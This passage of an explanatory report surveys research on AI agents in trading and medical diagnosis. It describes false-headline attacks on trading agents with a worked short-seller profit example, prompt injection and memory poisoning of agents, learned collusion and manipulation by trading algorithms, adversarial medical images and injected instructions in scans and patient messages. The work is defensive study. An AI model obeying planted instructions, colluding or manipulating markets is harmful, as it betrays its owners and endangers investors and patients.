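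In the other version, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset's value, so it moves the price slowly. Traders with a signal know that something has happened, so they learn more from earlier trades than the price reflects. By the study's formulas, two purchases in a row raise the price to only about 58. A third trader should then value the asset at about 69 even with a bad signal, and so follow the others and buy.

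| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price contains all earlier information: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price contains all earlier information: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price moves slowly: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price moves slowly: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

In the remaining decisions, traders mostly acted on one of the two signals and did nothing on the other, or did not trade at all. When the models ignored their signal, they always went against the majority.

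This is good evidence that the models did not copy other traders, but often they avoided it by ignoring what the other trades revealed. With the slow-moving price, following others would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, and they never did it. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. One agent with a bad signal bought at a price of about 15 because it valued the asset at 30, although the last four trades had all been sales. When Hansen and Lee alerted the models to each profitable chance to herd, they herded in 47% of decisions with the slow-moving price. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore bring back some of the herding that the untuned models avoided.

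The four models (two versions of Claude, one of Llama, and Amazon's Nova Pro) are old by the standards of late 2026, and they behaved differently. When the price contained all earlier information, Llama followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%. In a further test, where red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If a firm had been running a thousand copies of Claude 3.5, they would all have made the same mistake without herding.

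Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found behaviour much closer to following the crowd. They had 20 agents, all using the same model, trade in a market for a single share, and repeated the experiment with different models. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 and later fell back. Agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. A rising price reflects other agents' bids, so an agent that buys because the price is rising is following the others, even without knowing who they are.

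The size of the bubble depended heavily on the model. The mean squared gap between price and value was 114 with Llama 3.1 70B and 106 with GPT-4o mini, so prices were typically off by more than 10 on a share worth 14. With DeepSeek V3 and the newer Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was close to zero. Mixing two models in one market sometimes shrank the bubble, but in other pairings it was about as large as the more bubble-prone model produced alone. Prompts written to suppress particular biases also made bubbles smaller, while prompts written to strengthen them made bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use such prompts as guardrails. However, a broker that added a badly worded standing instruction to every customer's agent could make bubbles larger.

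The rules of the two games may explain why models ignored other traders in one and chased prices in the other. In the Federal Reserve game, the payoff depends on the asset's true value, and nobody can resell. In the bubble market, an agent that overpays can still profit if someone else pays more later. The agents' written reasoning during bubbles supports this explanation, since they described trying to profit from rising prices. However, the bubble market closely follows a famous 1988 experiment, and the models may have learned from accounts of it how such markets are supposed to behave.

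### Guessing what other investors will do

An investor in a fund may want to withdraw only because others might. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, gave this problem to two kinds of AI investor. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early and receive 1 each. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurts those who remain. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

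2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1.00 if 20 do, and 0.79 if 29 do. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better above 0.77. Between those values the right choice depends on what the others do.

The simpler investors used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Each investor kept one score for withdrawing and another for staying. After every round, it moved the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. After training, the investors coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

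Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The Q-learners began to withdraw far too often, even where staying was the better choice whatever anyone else did. When θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws. Even if an investor has learned this value correctly, five defaults in a row are enough to lower its score for staying to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. It then stays only in occasional random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on, so it has few chances to correct the score. The investors all withdraw because they share a learning rule and are exposed to the same defaults, not because they copy one another.

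The other investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's R1 model, all given the same prompt, with the randomness of its answers set to the minimum. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated average payoffs. But when θ was in the middle range, they formed different beliefs about one another: some expected the rest to stay, some expected them to withdraw, and others assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. As a result, some withdrew and others stayed, whereas the theory predicts that either all or none will withdraw.

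The same model, input and instructions could still lead to different actions. Anand and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness because it makes outcomes harder to predict, though it can also keep a withdrawal from becoming a full run. When each investor instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the 30 model runs settled on the same rule, which was to withdraw if the reading fell below a threshold. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew because their readings differed.

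Disagreement offers protection only when the choice is close. The runs split in those cases, as the football forecasters did, but below θ = 0.5 all 30 withdrew. The models in the simulated crash did not treat an accounting investigation as a close call. The withdrawal experiment also used a single language model and spelled out the payoffs in the prompt, which no real fund does.

### Why agents that ignore each other can still sell together

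The Federal Reserve experiment gave each trader a separate signal, which was wrong 30% of the time. Economists regard acting on separate signals as stabilising because many of the traders' mistakes cancel out. If all eight traders received the same wrong signal to sell, people would probably be divided, since they followed their signal only about half the time with the slow-moving price. Three of the four models followed their signal in every decision, so eight agents using those models would all sell. The consistency that counts against herding in the experiment would therefore make agents sell together when they share information. Hansen and Lee mention that economists call such coincidences "spurious herding", and they leave the risk from shared models to other research. They also suggest that AI might make traders' reactions more varied, but their own figures suggest the opposite for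 traders who have the same information.

Some randomness in each agent's decision offers little protection. If 400 agents running Luna decided independently, each with the 77% chance of selling that Wang and Saxena measured after the fake headline, about 308 would sell, with a standard deviation of only about 8. A researcher who measured the correlation between the agents' decisions after the headline appeared would find none. The danger depends on how much one piece of news raises every agent's chance of selling and how many agents read it within the same few minutes. Once the first sales lower the price, the agents may also start reacting to one another's sales.

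In June 2026, Democrats on the US House financial services committee sent the chair of the SEC a list of 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and herding by agents at registered brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank do not appear to have published any results yet from their joint work on herding. To be useful, such work would have to test current models and vary the model, the news and the instructions one at a time. It would also need brokers' records of which models and data feeds their customers' agents use, because laboratory correlations alone cannot show how similar the agents now in the market are.

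## False news, planted instructions and market manipulation by agents

If many agents read the same news and react to it in the same way, anyone who plants a false story can make them all sell at once. An attacker can also take over an agent through the text it reads, the tools it uses or the notes it keeps. Even without an attacker, an agent that learns from its profits may start manipulating prices or colluding with other agents because doing so is profitable.

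### False headlines and old hoaxes

In Wang and Saxena's tests, an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation made DeepSeek and Gemini sell every time and made Luna sell in most cases. The market snapshots covered three large companies (Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and ExxonMobil) and nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. So DeepSeek and Gemini sold even when the price had just risen 6%, a sign that other investors were not worried.

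The exact story mattered little. Wang and Saxena replaced the story about an investigation with one about a cut in the company's profit forecast or the resignation of its chief executive. They also tried a longer prompt, modelled on designs in which analysts summarise the market and a risk manager urges caution. With every combination of story and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the longer prompt and no headline, the models sold in only 4 or 5 of 27.

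The models also faced four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer-network equipment, cut the company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. In 2022, a fake account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly announced free insulin, and in 2023 a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon spread. Each model made 162 decisions on each hoax.

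| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with the president's name removed | 99% | 96% | at most 4% |
| Pentagon explosion | 99% | 90% | at most 4% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | 0% |

The AP tweet originally named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when his name was included. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. It had apparently recognised the event rather than judged whether the claim was plausible. Recognising a famous hoax doesn't help a model detect a new one, and in tests that use famous examples, it can make the model look more sceptical than it is. The Emulex result may show the same effect in reverse, because the replay used another company's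 name, which made the release harder to recognise.

Luna did better on the AP and Pentagon reports. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, and usually on an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. This may be because dozens of reporters would confirm an explosion in Washington within minutes, whereas a company's press release is normally the original source. If so, a forger would do better to imitate the company than a news agency.

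Each model had to answer with a single order and could not follow up its doubts by searching for a second report, though many real agents can. Human investors fell for all four hoaxes, but the study did not test people on the same material, so it cannot show that agents are more gullible. The clearer difference is that the agents reacted more uniformly. After an alarming headline, 400 copies of DeepSeek would all sell at their next decision, while some human investors would be asleep, busy or doubtful.

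### How a short seller profits

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Suppose an attacker sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $100 and then posts the fake headline. In the simulated market, the headline alone lowers the price by about 10 cents, which would earn the attacker at most $1,000. With 400 agents selling, the price falls to about $91. If the attacker buys the shares back at an average of $95, the profit is $50,000 before costs.

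The money comes mostly from the agents' owners. The 400 agents hold shares worth $12 million, and their owners lose about $624,000, or 5.2%, compared with keeping the shares. The attacker and the value traders split the gains, because both buy from the agents at low prices. This simplified example ignores the effect of the attacker's own trades on the price.

The attacker does not need to obtain a password or break into an agent. Filters against prompt injection are also unlikely to help, because the headline contains no instruction, only a plausible false statement. The Emulex hoax is a better example of an attacker profiting from a position taken beforehand than the AP hack, which Wang and Saxena use. The man who wrote the Emulex release had sold the stock short, whereas the AP hack was claimed by the Syrian Electronic Army, a group with political aims.

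The attacker needs the headline to reach many agents at about the same time. The simulation favors the attacker because nearly every agent sees the headline. In reality, agents that read news may use different feeds.

### Taking over the agent itself

An agent misled by false news still works for its owner, but an attacker who gets instructions into the agent's input can make it work for someone else. The instruction might be to ignore a limit on position size or to trade a forbidden stock. It might also be to slightly change a number that the agent uses to decide how much to buy, which is harder to notice.

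Wang and Saxena collect attack success rates from tests of agents built on recent models. In one set of tests, hidden instructions worked in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that researchers had refined by trial and error succeeded far more often, in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used general-purpose agents, so the rates could be lower for a trading product with its own safeguards.

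If a hijacked agent can place orders, the attacker can make it buy a thinly traded stock that the attacker wants to sell. If the agent can run programs, the attacker may gain access to the rest of the owner's computer.

A false entry in the agent's memory lasts longer than a single bad order. If an attacker plants a note in its trading records that a certain stock always recovers after a fall, the agent may buy that stock after every fall for weeks, and the losses will look like ordinary bad luck. Patlan and colleagues, whose work Wang and Saxena cite, used planted memories to make cryptocurrency agents transfer assets without authorisation.

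Hijacked agents could also infect others by posting the same instructions where other agents read them. If every hijacked agent passes the instructions on, ten agents read each post, and each reader has a 10.7% chance of obeying, one hijacked agent will hijack 10 × 0.107 = 1.07 others on average. Any average above 1 can produce a growing outbreak, so Wang and Saxena warn that one could start even against the most resistant of the three models. But because 1.07 is barely above 1, about six in seven such outbreaks would die out if each agent's response is independent, and with nine readers the average drops below 1. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, the average with ten readers is almost 3.

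### What the published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena studied how well trading agents guard against such attacks. They screened 127 papers and selected 15 designs described in enough detail to assess. Two reviewers rated each design based on its paper. The table shows the count for each security rating.

| Weak point | No protection described | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or manipulated information | 7 | 8 | 0 |
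| Injected instructions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Misuse of tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Tampering with memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| A hijacked agent harming others | 6 | 7 | 2 |

All nine full ratings went to designs that lack the vulnerable component. For example, attackers can't poison the long-term memory of an agent that doesn't have one. None of the papers describes an active defence good enough for a full rating.

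None of the designs records where its news came from or requires a second source before it acts. Several have a group of model-driven analysts debate each trade. Debate can correct one analyst's random mistake, but it is much less useful against a well-made forgery because all the analysts start from the same false report. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond.

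Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and Wang and Saxena had an AI model audit the code three times, with separate checks of the most important parts. None of the seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes. QuantAgent's paper, for example, describes a risk agent and an automatic stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

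The audit also found weaknesses that were not in the papers. In two of the programs, the model writes code that runs on the owner's computer without isolation. The same model reads news and social-media posts, so an attacker could use a malicious post to get their own code run on that machine. Four programs save notes to disk and reuse them later without checking their contents. In TradingAgents, planted text could pass for a record of one of the agent's own past decisions, with a false lesson drawn from it.

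These findings concern research prototypes. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the danger arises when someone connects one to a real account. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars, which shows wide interest but not how many people trade with it. A poor rating means only that the paper does not describe a protection. Commercial products may have protections that their makers don't publish.

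The individual ratings are less certain than the overall pattern. An AI model that rated the same papers disagreed with the human reviewers on 53% of the judgements, and ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. The absence of hard limits in the code is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on how a reviewer interprets a description.

### How trading algorithms learn to collude

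Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied whether trading algorithms can learn to collude without being told to and with no way to communicate. Their simulated traders have information about what an asset is worth and learn by trial and error which orders earn the most.

A simpler example with two traders shows why buying less can be more profitable. A share trades at $100, but both traders know it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price for all their shares.

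| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each could earn an extra $2,250 by competing for one round. If the other trader then competes in every later round, the first loses $2,000 a round compared with continued restraint, and after two of those rounds has lost more than it gained. An algorithm that gives enough weight to future profits can therefore learn to hold back, and to punish a partner that does not.

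The traders can detect cheating from the price, without exchanging messages. If both hold back, the price should be $106, so a price of $107.50 means that one of them bought too much. This works only while other people's trading moves the price very little. If random orders move it by several dollars, neither trader can tell cheating from noise, and the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating.

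Dou and colleagues found profits above the competitive level even in noisy markets, but for a different reason. They call it "artificial stupidity", according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work. When a random price movement goes against a trader, a large order loses more than a small one. After a few such losses, an algorithm may stop placing large orders even if they are profitable on average, just as the Q-learning investors gave up on a sound fund after a run of defaults. If all the traders learn this way, they all trade too cautiously, and each benefits from the others' caution.

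Only the first mechanism resembles a cartel. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes how researchers tell the two apart in algorithms that set shop prices. They force one algorithm to cut its price and check whether its rivals retaliate and later return to high prices. This test separates the two mechanisms because algorithms that are merely cautious have no incentive to retaliate.

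For other investors, the result is similar in both cases. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the true value under competition but only halfway under collusion. Dou and colleagues also found lower liquidity, which makes a later rush to sell more damaging. Collusion alone would not be a catastrophic failure, since it costs many investors a little and does not cause a sudden collapse.

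It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. The simulated traders meet the same few opponents repeatedly under fixed rules, while real competitors enter, leave and change their methods. The algorithms also learn directly from their profits, unlike a language model that a retail customer instructs in plain English. A $1,000 account is too small to move the price, so learned collusion is more plausible among a few large firms than among Robinhood's customers.

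### Exploiting investors who follow trends

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) reports a later finding by Dou and Goldstein that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors". These investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Economists have known since at least 1990 how speculators can exploit investors who follow price trends. Suppose informed speculators buy a share they know is worth $100, pushing the price to $102. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, which takes the price to $106. The speculators sell to them on the way up, and the trend-followers lose money when the price returns to $100. This strategy requires planning, because the speculators first have to pay more than the share is worth, and an algorithm that judges each trade only by its immediate result would learn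 not to do that. The speculators also do better if they wait for one another, because the first to sell may end the rise before the trend-followers have bought.

Some language-model agents already behave like these victims, as DeepSeek did when it sold after steep price falls. A speculator who knew this could sell first, wait for the agents to follow and buy back at a lower price, without inventing any news. A false headline might get its author investigated, but a large sale is much harder to tell apart from ordinary trading.

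### The Bank of England's warnings and the evidence from real markets

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described both dangers before language-model agents reached retail customers. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) imagined two trading algorithms built on neural networks. One, "Val", estimates what assets are worth. Hall worried that a tiny change in market prices, accidental or deliberate, might flip Val's decision from buying to heavy selling, as an adversarial example changes how a model classifies an image. Observers might not know whether Val had made an error or found something important in the prices.

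The trading algorithm "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and profits from it. Hall, citing Dou and colleagues, argued that Flo could learn to collude. Hall also argued that it could learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, which would give it a reason to make any shock worse. A firm might test Flo for months in calm markets and see nothing wrong. Hall suggested training such algorithms on the rules against market abuse, but warned that an algorithm might learn to avoid getting caught instead of obeying them.

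*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) also warns that trading agents can learn manipulative strategies. Its case study is about spoofing, which in markets means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. The case study is there to demonstrate a proposed system of controls, so it is not evidence that agents are spoofing on real exchanges.

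Hall said in 2024 that he was describing possible future risks, not anything he saw in the market. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His November 2026 warning, reported by Jakubowski, covered largely the same dangers he had described with Flo, but by then retail customers could hand an account to an agent. The full Committee's stability assessment that month also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

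Financial firms still mostly keep people in charge. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed systems described in the survey as agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Most of these systems are therefore not autonomous agents in the sense used here.

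False news is the only danger in this section with a clear record in real markets, and the hoaxes of 2000 and 2013 worked on people and conventional algorithms. There is no confirmed public case of a hijacked language-model agent moving a market, or of trading agents learning to collude on an exchange. The lack of cases is more reassuring for hijacking than for collusion, because the owner of a hijacked agent may notice orders they never wanted, while colluding algorithms would leave no messages and their small orders would look like ordinary caution.

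## Manipulated inputs to medical diagnosis

A model that helps diagnose patients relies on scans, messages, notes and reference material from many people. An attacker who changes any of these may change the diagnosis without altering the model. Researchers have done this many times in simulations, though there is no confirmed public case involving a real patient. The attacks vary widely in how much access they require and how many patients they could affect.

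### From a scan to an order

Suppose a patient with a persistent cough has a CT scan at an outside imaging centre, which sends the images to the hospital. Hospital software gives a model the images, the patient's description of the symptoms and the medical record. The model may also look up a guideline before reporting that the lungs look healthy or that a nodule needs a biopsy. A doctor then decides what to do next, unless an autonomous agent orders the biopsy or closes the case itself.

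False material can enter at every step before the order. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that hospitals receive many images from outside, some on unprotected discs, and would probably send them to another company that runs the model. Patient records are also less first-hand than they seem, because clinicians copy text into them from earlier notes and other systems, as Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) note in *The Model Knows Better*.

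A false scan causes errors in one patient's diagnosis, but a false guideline could cause errors for every patient with the same condition. False training material could cause these wider errors at every hospital that uses the model.

### Images altered to fool a model

A change too small for a person to see can reverse an image classifier's diagnosis. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes successful attacks on three accurate medical classifiers. In one example, a classifier judged a photograph of a mole benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise but wasn't, it judged the same mole malignant with 100% confidence. The team's earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), reports that some of the models had the same design as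 systems already in clinical use.

A simplified classifier shows why such a faint pattern is enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by either +1 or −1, adds up the results and calls the mole malignant if the total is high enough. If random noise shifts every pixel up or down by one unit, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about √100,000, or 316. An attacker who knows the multipliers can shift every pixel by one unit in the direction that raises the total, which moves it by 100,000, about 316 times as far. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they are vulnerable for much the same reason.

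Adversarial examples can also be made without a hidden pattern. Finlayson and colleagues say that rotating a photograph to a particular angle, or replacing a few words in a note with synonyms, can change a model's output. It would be hard to call this fraud, since a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

Finlayson was more concerned about billing than about doctors using these methods to harm patients, which he did not expect. He told Axios (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019) that there are "way more effective ways to kill a person". American doctors and hospitals usually earn more when they bill for more expensive procedures, and some already bill for more than they did. An insurer might respond by requiring a classifier to confirm that a mole is malignant before paying for its removal. A dishonest clinic could then submit a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer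 learned to catch that, the clinic could instead make an invisible change to the right patient's photograph.

The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) suggests asking, as a general test, whether the person sending the data and the person running the model want the same result. A patient and a hospital usually do, but a clinic and an insurer often do not. Some manipulation could even be well meant, as when a doctor adds certain phrases to a record so that an insurer's algorithm approves a strong painkiller for a patient who badly needs it.

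Billing fraud can harm patients as a side effect. For example, a false cancer diagnosis can stay in a patient's record and lead to more tests or treatment. Manipulating drug trials could affect far more people. Finlayson and colleagues warn that if regulators let algorithms measure trial results, a company could alter the images taken after treatment to make a drug look effective. A drug that does not work might then reach everyone with the disease.

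Developers can train classifiers to resist such changes, but at the time this made them noticeably less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues also propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. If anyone altered even one pixel before the image reached the model, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would not help if someone took the photograph at a misleading angle.

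### Tumours added to or removed from scans

An invisible pattern fools the model, but the picture looks unchanged to a doctor. A more elaborate attack changes what the scan shows. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues trained a neural network to add realistic lung tumours to CT scans or to replace real ones with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists who did not know about the manipulation accepted almost all the altered scans as genuine. Even after they were warned, they misread most of them. The altered scans also fooled a cancer-detection model.

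Having a doctor check the model's answer against the same altered scan is therefore no safeguard. Comparing the scan with an earlier one, or repeating it, would work better, because the attacker would have to alter both. A digital fingerprint of the original scan, stored by the scanner, would also reveal the change. Mirsky's team showed, with a hospital's permission, that someone who gained physical access to its radiology department could intercept scans on the internal network. Image-generating software and the models that read scans have both improved a great deal since 2019, so detection rates may now be higher or lower than those originally reported.

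### Instructions hidden in images and video

Vision-language models take both images and text as input and can read words inside an image, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection in a scan. Clusmann and colleagues tested this with images from 18 patients with cancer, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, photographs of skin and slides of tissue. They placed an instruction to report a healthy organ in the accompanying text, in the image or in the image before it. All four models were susceptible across 594 attacks.

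| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The reported attack success rates, from 33% to 67%, are lower than the figures in the last column because they leave out cancers the models missed anyway. The cancers were conspicuous, so a model that misses 17 to 41% of them without an attack is not ready to diagnose patients. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, text a person would hardly notice was about as harmful as text in plain view.

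Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content. This did not help GPT-4o, Claude 3 or Reka Core. Instructions to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. All these models date from 2024. Every image contained a cancer, so the study could not test whether an attacker can also make a model report a disease that is not there.

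A later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), did test both directions. The researchers showed four models 100 short clips and asked, for example, whether a needle was visible or whether the patient was bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four, answered 80% of the questions correctly. Misleading text shown throughout the clip lowered its accuracy to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared for only a moment did less damage, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

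In the clips with bleeding, text denying it made all four models less accurate. In the clips without bleeding, text claiming there was some had a larger effect on some of the models. Qwen correctly recognised 70% of these clips before the attack and only 3% during it. There were only ten clips of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Either mistake could be dangerous if an agent controlled equipment or advised a surgeon in real time, because a missed bleed delays treatment and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention.

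The researchers then asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before answering. The misleading text made these descriptions less accurate too. A doctor who checks the model's reasoning may therefore find a description that fits the wrong answer, which weakens a common safeguard. Asking for reasoning also had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack: accuracy rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen and fell from 50% to 37% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

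### False medical advice in a conversation

An attacker can also change a patient's message before it reaches the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun et al., JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested this in 12 simulated medical situations. The researchers ran each situation three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an attack. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack and 4 of 108 without it.

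For moderately risky advice, the researchers tailored the false text to the patient's situation so that the recommendation seemed reasonable. For the most dangerous advice, they invented studies or guidelines that supported it. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model repeated the bad advice when the patient asked a follow-up question. A patient who asks again to be sure may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

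Larger models did no better in a smaller test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in 14 of 15 attacked conversations. None of them recommended it without the attack. To obtain the drug after a chatbot recommended it, she would still need a prescription and a pharmacist willing to fill it. An agent that writes prescriptions could provide the first of these itself.

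### Counting severe harm instead of successful attacks

An attack can succeed without putting a patient in serious danger. For example, a model might cite a fabricated study but still recommend the right treatment. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, February 2026) introduced the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, which measures how often attacks succeed separately from how often they put a patient in serious danger. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks. The false instruction is in the user's question in 644 of these and in a document the model has looked up in the other 582. The cases that aren't attacks are ordinary or ambiguous questions, which show whether a defence makes the model refuse legitimate requests.

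A judge, itself a language model, rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark then calculates two rates:

attack success rate = answers rated 2 or higher / all attacked cases

clinical harm event rate = answers rated 3 or higher / all attacked cases

The two rates differ by the share of answers rated exactly 2 (moderate harm). The table shows both for five of the 13 models, without any added defence.

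| Model | Question: attack success | Question: severe harm | Document: attack success | Document: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

The rates of attack success and severe harm are close when the attack is in the question. Such an attack usually calls for a specific decision about treatment, dose or urgency, so a model that follows it gives dangerous advice. A false document more often affects how the model frames its answer or what it cites, and the patient may still get tolerable advice. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had exactly the same attack success rate with false documents, so a hospital that compared only that rate would consider them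 equally safe, but Llama's answers were severely harmful more than 20 times as often.

The last two models in the table had extra medical training but were still vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Such training does not necessarily make a model better at identifying untrustworthy documents.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The judge made 8,515 ratings across 13 models and five defence settings, or 131 attacked cases for each combination, so Qwen's 1.6% is probably a single answer. More than a quarter of the judge's ratings were unreadable, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted these as unsafe, which raises the rates. The main judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, also rated its own answers and those of related models. However, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the models in a similar order as the judge.

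The benchmark also assumes that the model has already retrieved the false document. The overall chance of severe harm is smaller:

chance of severe harm = chance of retrieving the document × chance of severe harm once retrieved

If Llama retrieved a false document for 1% of relevant questions and gave a severely harmful answer in 37.5% of those cases, about 0.4% of the questions would get severely harmful answers. The risk to any one patient would be fairly low, but 100,000 questions would still lead to about 375 such answers. In the hospital's records, they would be scattered among many correct answers and might look like ordinary mistakes.

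### Groups of medical agents

Several research systems have a group of agents discuss each patient so that they can correct one another. Sakib and colleagues tested two of these, MDAgents and MedAgents, on 591 medical exam questions. They added one passage arguing for a wrong answer to each patient's record and measured how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one. In one case, a note citing an expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance.

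| System | No defence | Best earlier defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion gave little protection because all the agents read the same false passage, as with the trading agents that debate one forged report. If three agents made independent mistakes, each with a 28.7% chance, a majority would be wrong only 20% of the time, but MDAgents with Qwen was wrong more often. With Llama, a majority vote would not have helped even if the mistakes had been independent, because voting raises the error rate when each voter is wrong more than half the time.

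The new defence, published in October 2026, builds on evidence that a model often has the knowledge to spot a false passage but fails to use it while making a decision. When a model had followed the false passage, Sakib and colleagues asked it to check that passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage in 84 to 89% of cases.

The defence therefore separates the two tasks. One model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another checks whether any judgement supports the group's answer. If one does, a further check compares all the judgements with the findings and removes any that the findings do not support. The group then decides again. The defence changed accuracy on records without an attack by less than half a percentage point.

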